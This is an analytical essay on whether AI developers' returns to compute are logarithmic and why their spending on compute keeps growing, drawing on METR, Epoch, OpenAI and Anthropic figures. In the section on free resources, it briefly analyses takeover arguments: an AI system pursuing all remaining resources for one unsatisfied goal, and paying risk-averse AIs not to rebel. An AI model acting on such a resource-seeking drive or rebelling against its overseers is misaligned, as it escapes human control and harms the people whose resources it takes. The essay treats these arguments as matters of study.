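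Working time is a more natural unit for useful labour. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with 50% success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Training compute has doubled about every 158 days. The horizon has therefore grown roughly as compute to the power 0.8 over the full series, which is close to proportional, and to the power 1.8 since 2024, so on this measure recent returns to compute have been increasing.

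METR's recent measurements are its least reliable. It published the 89-day figure before a correction in March 2026 that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least" 16 hours. This comparison also overstates compute's contribution, for the same reasons as the comparison using the index. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, a few months after growth in the index did, and considered the two findings consistent. *General capability* suggests that the two measures may share an artefact, since people choose benchmarks with current models in mind.

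There is still some evidence that compute drives the horizon. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the horizon as a product of training compute and algorithms, with investment in compute also speeding up work on algorithms. Because compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the growth of OpenAI's compute slows as the company projects, the model predicts that AI will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than extrapolating the trend suggests. They describe their experimental support as limited, and the result depends on the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as spending on compute allows.

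The index and the time horizon can be consistent with each other, since at the rates since 2024, each doubling of the horizon goes with about 3.4 points on the index. Whether returns have diminished therefore depends on whether moving from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks is worth the same as moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, or twice as much.

### The form of premise 2 that survives

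Premise 2 is defensible in a narrow form. While a developer sticks with one method, and until the test starts to run out of unsolved problems, each equal gain in benchmark score takes roughly the same multiple of compute. This has held over the range tried so far, but pre-training loss improves by less with each doubling.

The narrow form of the claim supports the argument less than it seems to, because developers haven't stuck with one method. When improving models through larger pre-training runs became expensive, they turned to longer inference and to RL, where a tenfold increase in compute initially added little to the total cost. An agent whose returns follow a single logarithmic curve can't switch methods like this. Developers may therefore have kept increasing their spending partly because they found new, cheaper ways to improve, as any buyer would, which is little evidence that they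 would keep doing so as returns fell.

The wider claim that developers' *benefit* is logarithmic in compute does not follow from any of these curves, because a company doesn't want index points for their own sake. Its returns since 2024 have been falling if its benefit tracks the index, but not if its benefit tracks the length of task its models can do. Only in the first case does its continued buying of compute need explaining. Benchmarks can't settle which case is right, since they don't measure how much a point is worth to the company.

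## When does an actor with logarithmic returns keep multiplying its resources?

Whether an actor keeps buying compute depends on how much it values each gain and what the compute costs. Suppose premise 2 holds in its wider form, so that the actor's benefit, and not only a test score, is logarithmic in compute. Suppose also that the actor has no rivals, so other actors' spending doesn't affect the value of its own.

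### Fixed stakes give flat spending

Let *C* be the amount of compute the actor buys and *p* the price of one unit. The stakes, *k*, are what one unit of benefit is worth to the actor in money. Its benefit is then *k* ln *C*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by 1 each time *C* grows about 2.72-fold, so a doubling is always worth about 0.69*k*. After paying for the compute, the actor keeps

*k* ln *C* − *pC*

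The slope of ln *C* is 1/*C*, so one more unit adds about *k*/*C* to the benefit, and it costs *p*. The actor gains by buying more while *k*/*C* is greater than *p*, and loses by it afterwards. The best amount is where the two are equal:

*C* = *k*/*p*

This is the satiation point. Spending there is *pC* = *k*, whatever the price.

Suppose the stakes are $300 million and a unit of compute costs $3 million. The actor buys 100 units, because the 100th adds slightly more than $3 million of benefit and the 101st would add slightly less. If the price falls to $1.5 million, the actor buys 200 units and again spends $300 million. The agent in the earlier example, which would give up at most 100 units' worth of other things for each doubling, has stakes of 100/0.69, or about 144 units. It would stop at that amount if it could buy any quantity, but it stopped at 128 because it could only buy whole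 doublings.

Better algorithms don't change the spending either. If new methods make each unit of compute do the work of *A* units, the benefit becomes *k* ln(*AC*) = *k* ln *A* + *k* ln *C*. The actor gains *k* ln *A*, but an extra unit of compute still adds *k*/*C*, so the actor buys the same amount as before.

There is one exception: if a run must reach some minimum size to be useful, the actor may prefer to buy nothing. Spending *k* is worthwhile only if it buys more than about 2.72 times that minimum, because otherwise the benefit is smaller than *k*. Once compute becomes cheap enough, the actor goes from spending nothing to spending *k* and stays at that level.

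Fixed stakes therefore explain very little of the growth in developers' compute and spending. Chips give 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, so an actor with fixed stakes would increase its compute 1.49-fold a year without spending more. Over six years its compute would grow about 11-fold, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Something other than fixed stakes must also explain why training costs rise 3.5-fold a year.

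### Growing stakes

The simplest possible explanation is that the stakes grow. Since spending equals *k*, the stakes must rise 3.5-fold a year for spending to rise at that rate. After six years, a doubling of compute would have to be worth about 1,800 times as much to the actor as it was at the start.

Stakes can grow like this without any change in how compute turns into capability. Suppose a company sells one model to *N* customers, each of whom would pay *v* more for every unit of improvement. Its stakes are *Nv*. If it has ten times as many customers, each unit of improvement is worth ten times as much, but the training run costs the same. Stakes also depend on expectations. An actor that decides a very large prize is twice as likely as it had thought may double its spending before it has sold anything.

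This explanation can fit any spending record exactly if *k* follows the right path. Growing stakes therefore explain the developers' spending only if evidence other than the spending itself shows that improvements became more valuable.

### A budget smaller than the stakes

An actor may also have less money than it would like to spend. If its budget *M* is less than *k*, it spends everything, because even the last dollar brings in *k*/*M* dollars of benefit, which is more than one. Its spending then grows exactly as fast as *M* until *M* reaches *k*.

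An actor with stakes of $300 million and a budget of $10 million gets $30 from its last dollar. One would expect investors to offer such an actor more money, so a budget can stay far below the stakes only if something, such as uncertainty, holds back investors or the actor itself. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why the company wasn't buying far more compute if it expected extremely capable AI within a few years. Amodei answered that developers must commit to data centres a year or two ahead. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year on the assumption that its revenue would keep growing tenfold, and revenue then grew only fivefold, the company would go bankrupt. On this account, a developer's budget follows the revenue it can be reasonably sure of, so its spending can grow quickly as its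 revenue does, even if its stakes have been enormous all along.

Budgets can also grow when resources bring in more resources. *The Kelly Criterion*, a chapter of an online text on optimisation, describes an investor who reinvests everything at each stage. Wealth after *N* stages is the starting wealth multiplied by the return at every stage. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the investor can maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth by maximising the expected logarithm of the return at each stage. This also gives the fastest long-run growth.

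An investor with logarithmic benefit that can bet repeatedly at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time, stakes a fifth of its wealth each round. If it keeps staking that fraction, its wealth grows about 2% a round over the long run and doubles roughly every 34 rounds. But logarithmic returns aren't the reason this investor accumulates. Anyone who prefers more final wealth to less, and has nothing better to do with the money meanwhile, would reinvest too. The logarithm determines how much the investor risks at a time. An investor whose benefit rose in proportion to wealth would bet everything every round, and almost certainly end up with nothing.

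### Two uses that share a budget

The satiation point at *k*/*p* depends on the first formula's assumption that a dollar the actor doesn't spend on compute is worth exactly a dollar, however many dollars it already has. This is reasonable for a company that can return spare money to its owners, but less so for an actor whose other uses of money also have falling returns.

Suppose the actor has two uses for its budget *M*, and the benefit of each is logarithmic:

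*a*₁ ln *X* + *a*₂ ln *Y*

*X* and *Y* are the amounts it buys, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the weights it puts on them. If it spends *x* dollars on the first use and *y* on the second, the last dollar adds *a*₁/*x* in one place and *a*₂/*y* in the other. If these differ, the actor can do better by moving money to the use where the last dollar adds more. It can do no better when they are equal, and then the first use gets the share

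*x*/*M* = *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂)

With weights of 1 and 3, the first use gets a quarter of the budget, whether that means $2.5 million out of $10 million or $250 million out of $1 billion. If the budget grows 3.5-fold a year, so does spending on each use. Neither use has a satiation point in dollars, because the value of an extra dollar falls at the same pace for compute and for the alternative. A change in the price of compute affects how much compute the actor gets, but not the share of the budget it spends on compute.

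Amodei reasoned in much this way when Patel suggested that a developer that could speed up its progress should put well over half of its compute into training. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference, and the inference supports $150 billion of revenue. Raising training spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would make the training run 1.4 times as large, about half a doubling. Taking that $20 billion from inference would give up about $60 billion of revenue if customers wanted the capacity. Amodei concluded that because returns are logarithmic, a company spends a middling fraction of its compute budget on training, "not 5%, not 95%".

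Logarithmic returns keep the share of the budget spent on training constant, but the size of that share depends on how much weight the company gives to improvements and to serving customers. If improvements mattered a twentieth as much as serving customers, the share for training would be about 5% at any budget. The two weights are comparable because, as Amodei also points out, a company that never trains loses its customers and one that never serves them can't raise money.

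The fixed-share rule also implies that spending on compute can't outgrow the budget for long. Amodei drew the same conclusion for the whole industry. He estimated that compute was growing about threefold a year and guessed that AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, so he expected the growth in training budgets to level out eventually. If an actor's budget grows 20% a year and it spends a fixed share on compute, its compute spending doubles about every four years.

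### When value rises exponentially with capability

In the cases so far, the actor benefits equally from each step in capability. Ord and Altman both suggested that the money a developer earns may rise much faster than its models' scores. Suppose each doubling of compute raises capability by the same amount, and each such step multiplies the value by the same factor. Value is then an exponential function of a logarithm, which is a power:

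*V*·e^(*b* ln *C*) = *V*·*C*^*b*

*V* is the value that one unit of compute would produce, and *b* measures how quickly value grows with compute. Each doubling of compute multiplies value by 2^*b*, which is a 41% increase at *b* = 0.5 and a 100% increase at *b* = 1.

An extra unit of compute now adds *bV*·*C*^(*b*−1). Setting this equal to the price gives, for *b* below 1,

*C* = (*bV*/*p*)^(1/(1−*b*))

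so there is still a finite best amount. But spending no longer stays flat. It is proportional to (1/*p*)^(*b*/(1−*b*)), which rises as compute gets cheaper, because the additional compute is now worth more than it costs at the old level of spending. The effect is small when *b* is low and enormous when *b* is close to 1.

| *b* | Rise in value from a doubling of compute | Compute bought after the price halves | Spending after the price halves |
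|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 2.5 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 68% | 16 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 87% | 1,024 times | 512 times |

Optimal spending is always the fraction *b* of the value produced. If *b* is 0.5, an actor spends half of what it earns from its compute, so comparing its spending with its earnings gives a rough check on any proposed value of *b*.

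When *b* is 1 or more, there is no finite best amount. At 1, each unit adds the same value, so an actor that gains from buying one unit gains as much from each further unit. Above 1, each unit adds more than the one before, so once the actor is large enough to cover its costs, it should buy as much as it can pay for. On Altman's "super-exponential" account, *b* would rise with scale until it passed 1, after which only the budget would limit spending.

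*Will we run out of data?* (2022) uses a model of this kind to forecast how developers would use up the supply of human-written text. Demand for a model's output rises as a power, *r*, of the reduction in its loss, and the loss falls as compute to the power −0.15. Profit keeps rising with training compute only if *r* exceeds 1/0.15, or about 7, which is the condition that *b* = 0.15*r* is greater than 1. Halving the loss takes about 100 times as much compute, so demand would have to grow at least 100-fold each time the loss halved. The paper treats rising profit as the expected case, in which developers spend up to their compute budget or until they run out of data. If demand responds less strongly, profit rises with compute only up to a satiation point.

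### What value of *b* would match the spending?

We can solve the formula for the *b* that would make the observed growth in spending the best choice for a lone actor. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of *e* each year and *V* stays constant, spending grows by a factor of *e*^(*b*/(1−*b*)) each year. Setting this factor to the observed 3.5, with *e* = 1.49, gives *b*/(1−*b*) = ln 3.5 / ln 1.49 ≈ 3.14, so *b* is about 0.76.

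Better algorithms, as well as better chips, have made capability cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) combines price-performance with algorithmic efficiency, the performance a model gets from each operation. The two multiply, so an actor that cares about performance gets more per dollar from either. With algorithms cutting compute needs threefold a year, the combined gain is 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5-fold. Then *b*/(1−*b*) = ln 3.5 / ln 4.47 ≈ 0.84, and *b* is about 0.46. The values of *b* are lower with the slower cost growth of 2.4-fold a year that Cottier's team found.

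| Yearly growth in spending | Source of cheaper capability | *b* needed | Rise in value per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | Chips only | 0.76 | 69% |
| 3.5-fold | Chips and algorithms | 0.46 | 37% |
| 2.4-fold | Chips only | 0.69 | 61% |
| 2.4-fold | Chips and algorithms | 0.37 | 29% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of *b*. They assume that developers have no rivals, always spend the best amount, and face a constant *V*. The last assumption matters a great deal. If *V* doubled every year, for instance because the number of customers did, 3.5-fold growth in spending with better chips and algorithms would need a *b* of only about 0.2. If *V* grew 3.5-fold a year, *b* could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the case would reduce to logarithmic returns with growing stakes. We can't tell from spending figures alone how much of the growth is due to *b* and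 how much to rising *V*.

The timing of spending could help a little, because price-performance barely rose in the year to mid-2024 and then jumped. A lone actor with *b* at 0.76 that responded only to chip prices would have raised its spending by about a fifth in the slow year and almost ninefold in the fast one. If it also responded to algorithmic progress, with *b* at 0.46, the rises would have been about 2.6-fold and 4.5-fold. The second path is smoother and looks more like how companies that plan data centres years ahead behave, but a trend fitted through a few large runs is too coarse to test either path.

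### A model of a lone developer

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, worked out the closest published version of this problem. They consider a monopolist that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Potential customers start paying only when the model is good enough for their purposes, and a parameter γ sets how fast such customers appear as quality rises. The highest price the company can charge rises in proportion to quality when γ = −1, and with the logarithm of quality when γ = 0.

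Hao and Merrill calculated upper limits on how fast the company's optimal training spending could grow. They assumed that chips improve 1.37-fold a year, an earlier Epoch figure, and algorithms threefold. The limit was about 4.1-fold a year at γ = 0 and about 7.6-fold at γ = −1. They compared these limits with Epoch's figure of fivefold growth in training compute and concluded that developers are spending too fast for γ = 0, which they considered a reasonable default. The two rates match at γ ≈ −0.77, where the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

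The comparison has two faults, which work in opposite directions. The first is that the formula gives expenditure in dollars, while the fivefold figure is growth in FLOP. The matching dollar figure is 3.5-fold, which is within the limit even at γ = 0. The second is that an upper limit can be far above the best choice, and Hao and Merrill suspected that a tighter one exists. One can solve for the best level of spending directly by leaving out the cost of inference, which becomes small relative to revenue in their model as compute gets cheaper. At γ = 0, revenue is proportional to the square of the logarithm of compute, because a better model lets the company both charge more and sell more. The best level of spending then rises by a roughly constant number of dollars with each doubling of compute, which is close to flat.

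At γ = −1, the most favourable case Hao and Merrill allow, revenue rises as compute to the power *b* = 0.3. If chips and algorithms together give a 4.5-fold gain each year, optimal spending then grows about 1.9-fold a year. For it to grow 3.5-fold, γ would have to be about −1.5, so that each improvement in quality added more to the price than the last. Hao and Merrill called that choice unconventional, suitable for someone who expects AI to be far more transformative than other technologies. They also counted the threefold gain from algorithms as a gain in quality. In their scaling law this cuts the compute needed for a given quality nearly 40-fold a year, which is another reason their limits are too high.

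Solved this way, their model makes a lone developer's 3.5-fold growth in spending look like the best choice only if demand rises faster than quality or the market grows quickly. It leaves out rivals and any effect of better AI models on the speed of research, either of which could change the result.

Hao and Merrill also considered a developer that has run out of training text. In their scaling law, model size and text must grow together, so a larger model adds nothing without more text. The best run then has a fixed size in FLOP. As chips improve, that run costs less, so the company spends less. A shortage of an input that compute depends on can therefore put a hard ceiling on an actor's compute, even if its returns looked logarithmic before.

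### When resources cost nothing

The satiation points in these formulas exist only because the resource has a price. As *p* falls towards zero, the satiation point *k*/*p* grows without limit. If the resource is free and the actor has no other use for whatever it would give up to get it, a logarithmic benefit has no satiation point, because the marginal benefit *k*/*C* is always above zero.

A logarithmic curve has no turning point, so an actor with logarithmic returns has a reason to stop only when the next unit of resources costs more than it adds. Where the curve seems to flatten depends on the range plotted. On a chart from 1 to 100 units, it seems to flatten somewhere in the first quarter, but on a chart from 1 to a million, it seems to flatten much further out. Still, the idea that logarithmic returns contain their own stopping point is common. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and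 Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites research showing that wealthy nations are often past the "turning point" of the logarithmic curve that relates resources to well-being, and uses such diminishing returns to argue that very advanced AI systems would have reason to cooperate.

The paper also calls one case logarithmic even though its returns do flatten out. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability *π*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *π*)^*n*. With *π* at one half, the first attempt adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. If success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, an actor that must commit to all its attempts in advance should make 9. If attempts become 1,000 times cheaper, it should make 19. An actor with logarithmic returns would buy 1,000 times as much after the same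 fall in price. The restraint that the paper hopes for is therefore much more plausible for an actor whose returns flatten out than for one with logarithmic returns.

Free resources are a narrow case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if an agent's existing options stay available, at the same value and no extra cost, additional options can't lower the best expected value it can reach, because it can ignore them. The result is stronger with a logarithmic benefit, since every free unit adds something. The paper warns that real acquisition can take time, change the environment or provoke responses that reduce its value. These drawbacks all belong in *p*, so *p* is above zero for an agent that could take a resource without paying for it but would make enemies by doing so.

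*If Anyone Builds It* argues that one unsatisfied preference is enough to make an AI system want all of the universe's remaining resources. Suppose all of a system's many goals are satisfied except one, which has a logarithmic benefit and very small stakes. If the resources it would use have some other value to it, such as peace with the people who own them, it stops at *k*/*p*, which is early when *k* is small. If the satisfied goals leave no other use for its resources, the system faces the fixed-share problem with one use left, and the unsatisfied goal gets the entire budget however small its weight. So the conclusion follows when the system cares about nothing else that keeps competing for resources. A small preference for leaving other people's property alone could change the outcome, provided it doesn't satiate as well.

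Logarithmic returns also make an agent cautious about gambles. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, proposes training AI systems to choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that people could pay them not to rebel. But an agent with exactly logarithmic returns makes that choice only while it has less than $80. With $200 it takes the gamble, because the stakes are smaller relative to what it already has.

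### Growth before the satiation point

Until it stops, an actor that will eventually stop multiplying its resources looks the same as one that never will. Suppose two actors each start with a budget of $10 million that grows 3.5-fold a year. One has fixed stakes of $300 million and can put spare money to other uses. The other has no other use for its money.

| Year | Budget | Spending with stakes of $300 million | Spending with no other use for money |
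|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $35 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $123 million | $123 million | $123 million |
| 3 | $429 million | $300 million | $429 million |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

The two records are identical for three years, and would be for longer if the stakes were higher. But because growth is exponential, even very large stakes don't delay the difference by much. If the satiation point were 1,000 times higher, the first actor would stop about five and a half years later.

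Observed growth therefore sets only a minimum for the satiation point. If a lone actor with fixed stakes has raised its spending 3.5-fold a year for six years, its stakes must be at least about 1,800 times what it spent at the start. Its record would be the same whether its stakes were barely above its current spending or a million times higher. Growth in compute is weaker evidence still, because compute keeps growing as chips improve, even after the actor has reached its satiation point. In the table, if compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, the first actor's compute also grows by 49% a year from year 3 onwards, while its spending stays flat.

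An actor's response to a large windfall would be more revealing. An actor whose budget is below its stakes would spend all the extra money on compute, one that divides its money by fixed shares would spend part of it, and one already at its satiation point would spend none. The clearest sign of a satiation point would be a developer with spare cash that declined to buy more chips available at the going price. Even then, it might have stopped only at that price and would start buying again when a cheaper generation of chips arrived.

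## How much of the growth does commercial value explain?

Commercial value can explain most of the recent growth in developers' spending on compute. Model improvements have become worth more to developers because more customers pay for the models and each customer uses them more. For spending before 2026, this explanation works only if it includes revenue that investors expected but developers hadn't yet earned.

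The best evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published its revenue and compute figures together in January 2026, and Anthropic published its accounts in October, when it filed to go public.

### The developers' own account

In *Three Observations*, Altman bases his case for exponentially growing investment on the "super-exponential" growth in the "socioeconomic" value of intelligence, meaning what society gains from AI. A developer's spending depends on how much of that value it can charge for. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, the price per token fell about 150-fold. If prices fell tenfold a year, a developer that stopped improving its models would have to sell ten times as much each year to keep its revenue steady. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use,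 but he gave no figures for the increase in use or in value.

Measurements of how value changes with capability are hard to find. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), an online discussion of Toby Ord's essays, the commenter Ben West considered estimating value from METR's time horizons. If employers pay a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much. Value would then have risen in proportion to the horizon, which has grown faster than compute since 2024. West thought the constant wage was an implausible simplification.

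In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's growth as a "flywheel". In her account, compute enables research that produces better models, which attract more customers, whose payments fund more compute. "The cycle compounds," she wrote. Six months later, in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she added that cheaper AI makes more kinds of work worth doing. The company had just cut the price of one model by 80%, so customers would have to buy five times as many of its tokens to keep revenue from it steady.

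Whether such a cycle keeps compounding depends on *b*. Suppose a developer spends all its revenue on next year's compute, and revenue rises with the square root of compute (*b* = 0.5), with units chosen so that 100 units of compute earn exactly enough to buy 100 units. A developer that starts with 1 unit can buy 10 the next year, then about 32, 56 and 75. Its growth slows from tenfold in the first year to 1.3-fold in the fourth, and it never passes 100 units. If *b* were 1, compute would grow at the same rate every year. When *b* is below 1, the cycle slows down unless something else, such as cheaper chips or a growing market, keeps raising revenue.

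### OpenAI's revenue and its compute

Friar supported her account with three years of figures. She measured compute by the electric power it draws and revenue by its annualized rate at the time.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

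Both series roughly tripled each year. Friar concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster. If she is right, *b* is about 1 and OpenAI's returns in money haven't been falling.

The match between compute and revenue was so close that Ord was "a bit skeptical", and he noted that OpenAI hadn't explained which compute the figures covered. He accepted that the numbers were probably real, but not that compute was causing the revenue. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the weak effect of compute in the 2020 scaling law turned into revenue exactly in proportion to compute, and kept doing so while developers moved from pre-training to RL and inference. The link also depends on how much customers value better models, what rivals offer and whether new customers are still arriving.

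He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Alternatively, OpenAI might have set its prices to make revenue keep up with investors' funding. He didn't believe ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

Ord's argument from the scaling law applies to training. Revenue from selling a finished model can grow in proportion to compute without any scaling law, because twice as many chips can serve twice as many customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so if the split was similar in earlier years, its revenue could have grown in proportion to its total compute. But this requires customers waiting to buy, so it doesn't show that more compute at any time would have brought in proportionally more money.

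The one-to-one match also depends on measuring compute in gigawatts. Newer chips do more work with the same power, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. On that estimate, compute rose 16-fold while revenue rose tenfold, so revenue grew as compute to the power 0.83. This is closer to mildly falling returns, although we can't tell from three data points whether compute drives revenue or the reverse.

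Either direction of causation between compute and revenue weakens the case for treating developers as actors who keep spending despite falling returns. If more compute brings in proportionally more revenue, their returns aren't falling. If revenue pays for compute, their spending may have grown only because they had more money.

### Serving customers and doing research

Compute used to serve customers has proportional rather than logarithmic returns until demand is met. If one chip can answer a million questions a day and customers pay the same for each answer, two chips earn twice as much as one. Once a company has served everyone willing to pay the price, another chip earns nothing. This limit on useful chips rises as demand grows, so a company that keeps adding chips to meet growing demand is behaving like any other growing business.

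Training compute, by contrast, improves the model. A better model can raise the price, the number of customers and the amount each customer buys, but each improvement takes a larger multiple of compute. Judging how much of the growth comes from falling returns therefore requires knowing how much compute goes to each use.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated how Anthropic splits its compute between the two uses. The estimate is based on figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a company offers shares to the public, which Anthropic publicly filed on 26 October 2026.

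| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

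Serving paying customers accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in Anthropic's compute bill. Training, research and the company's own use of its models account for about 70%. So the proportional returns from selling a finished model can't explain most of the increase, and the value of better models has to. Some of the internal use is ordinary work, such as employees writing software with Claude, but Anthropic doesn't say how much.

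Revenue also grew much faster than the cost of serving customers. Anthropic brought in about $1.14 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving in the first half of 2025, and about $6.84 a year later. Part of this rise may reflect scarce capacity, since Anthropic said that customers wanted more compute than it had, and part may come from more efficient models.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

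The prospectus also shows that Friar's one-to-one link doesn't hold at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic attributed the rise to having bought its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier. Its compute didn't change with demand during the quarter, so the same compute earned more when more customers arrived.

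The ratio fell in the third quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported nine-month totals from an amended prospectus, and subtracting the first-half totals gives the third-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
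| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

After running short of the compute it had reserved, Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme also contributed.

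Ord's suggestion that revenue drives compute fits these figures better than Friar's account does. Revenue grew first, on capacity that Anthropic had already bought, and then the company paid a premium for more. But the figures cover only one company over a few quarters, and the earlier capacity had produced the models that customers were paying for.

The figures also provide evidence that the stakes are growing, which developers' spending alone can't provide. By September 2026, about 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900. More customers and more use per customer both raise the value of improving the model. Some of the extra spending may come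 from existing customers learning to use AI, which would have happened even without better models.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on compute. Growth then depended on investors, who had put $141.1 billion into the company by September 2026. They were buying a share of future revenue, and its 14-fold rise over the following year suggests they had good reason to expect it. But investors can also fund spending that never pays off, so a rise in funding is weaker evidence of commercial value than a rise in sales.

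### How much to spend on training

In the example that Amodei gave Patel in February 2026, a company spends $50 billion a year on training and $50 billion on inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue. He thought that another $20 billion might do more good in serving customers or hiring engineers than in training. His numbers imply a value for better models. Each dollar of inference supports $3 of revenue, as long as customers want the capacity. With logarithmic returns and stakes of *k*, the last dollar of training adds *k*/*T*, where *T* is the amount spent on training. Spending $50 billion is best if

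*k*/50 = 3

so *k* is $150 billion, and a doubling of training compute is worth 0.69 × 150, or about $104 billion a year. Moving to $70 billion would then add about $50 billion of benefit and give up $60 billion of revenue.

When Patel pressed for a larger training share at the expense of profit, Amodei replied that returns diminish after the first $50 billion a year. Patel answered that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". In the formula, Patel is right if *k* is at least $210 billion, which makes the best training budget at least $70 billion. They could agree about the logarithmic curve and still disagree about the budget, because they disagree about how much a better model is worth.

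The formula alone doesn't give the steady fraction that Amodei described. If *k* stays at $150 billion and inference keeps earning $3 per dollar, the company should spend $50 billion on training even with a $1 trillion compute budget. The fraction stays about the same only if the stakes grow with the business, or if inference also has falling returns, as in the fixed-share rule.

Amodei also said that demand determines the split. A developer buys its compute in advance, so if more customers arrive than expected, inference takes a larger share and leaves less for research. But in the first half of 2026, when demand exceeded supply, the share for training, research and internal use in Anthropic's accounts was about 66%, up from about 52% a year earlier. This may be because the company earned so much more from each dollar of inference that it could meet a lot of extra demand with little extra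 compute.

The same calculation gives an estimate of how much Anthropic expected from research. If customers would have bought more compute at the same price, the company gave up about $6.84 of revenue for each dollar of compute it didn't sell. It spent $5.93 billion on research and internal use, so *k* would have to be about $41 billion for the half-year, which makes doubling that compute worth about $28 billion. Anthropic's entire revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion. The estimate is rough, since selling more might have lowered prices, but it suggests that current sales can't justify the research budget. Future sales might, and Anthropic earned $17 billion in the following quarter alone.

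Amodei explained the same pattern with a model that costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving a $2 billion profit after training costs. That same year the company spends $10 billion training its successor, so it loses money even though each model makes a profit. In this example, the tenfold increase in training spending pays off only if revenue eventually grows by a similar factor. The need to stay ahead of rivals also affects the calculation, as the next section discusses.

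### Why Anthropic didn't buy more

Patel argued for buying more compute because the AI systems Amodei expects, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", could start their own companies if existing ones were slow to hire them, and could speed up AI research. He suggested that a developer with Amodei's expectations should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest.

Amodei replied that the industry couldn't produce that much by mid-2027. He was fairly confident that the AI would be ready within one to two years, but less sure when the revenue would arrive. A cure for a disease, for example, has to be tested, approved and manufactured before anyone pays for it, and he thought it could take one or two years, or even five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to follow.

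A developer has to commit to data centres before it knows how much revenue it will have. In Amodei's example, a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute a year would go bankrupt even if its revenue reached $800 billion. Amodei therefore chose to buy enough compute for strong growth but not for the full tenfold rise, and accepted that he might have to turn customers away.

His reasoning would make sense even if returns weren't falling, because buying too much compute can end the company, while buying too little means losing some sales and buying expensive short-term compute. Anthropic bore the smaller cost in the third quarter. Its revenue growth slowed to 47% that quarter, which would compound to about 4.7-fold over a year. That is close to the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had bought enough compute for tenfold growth.

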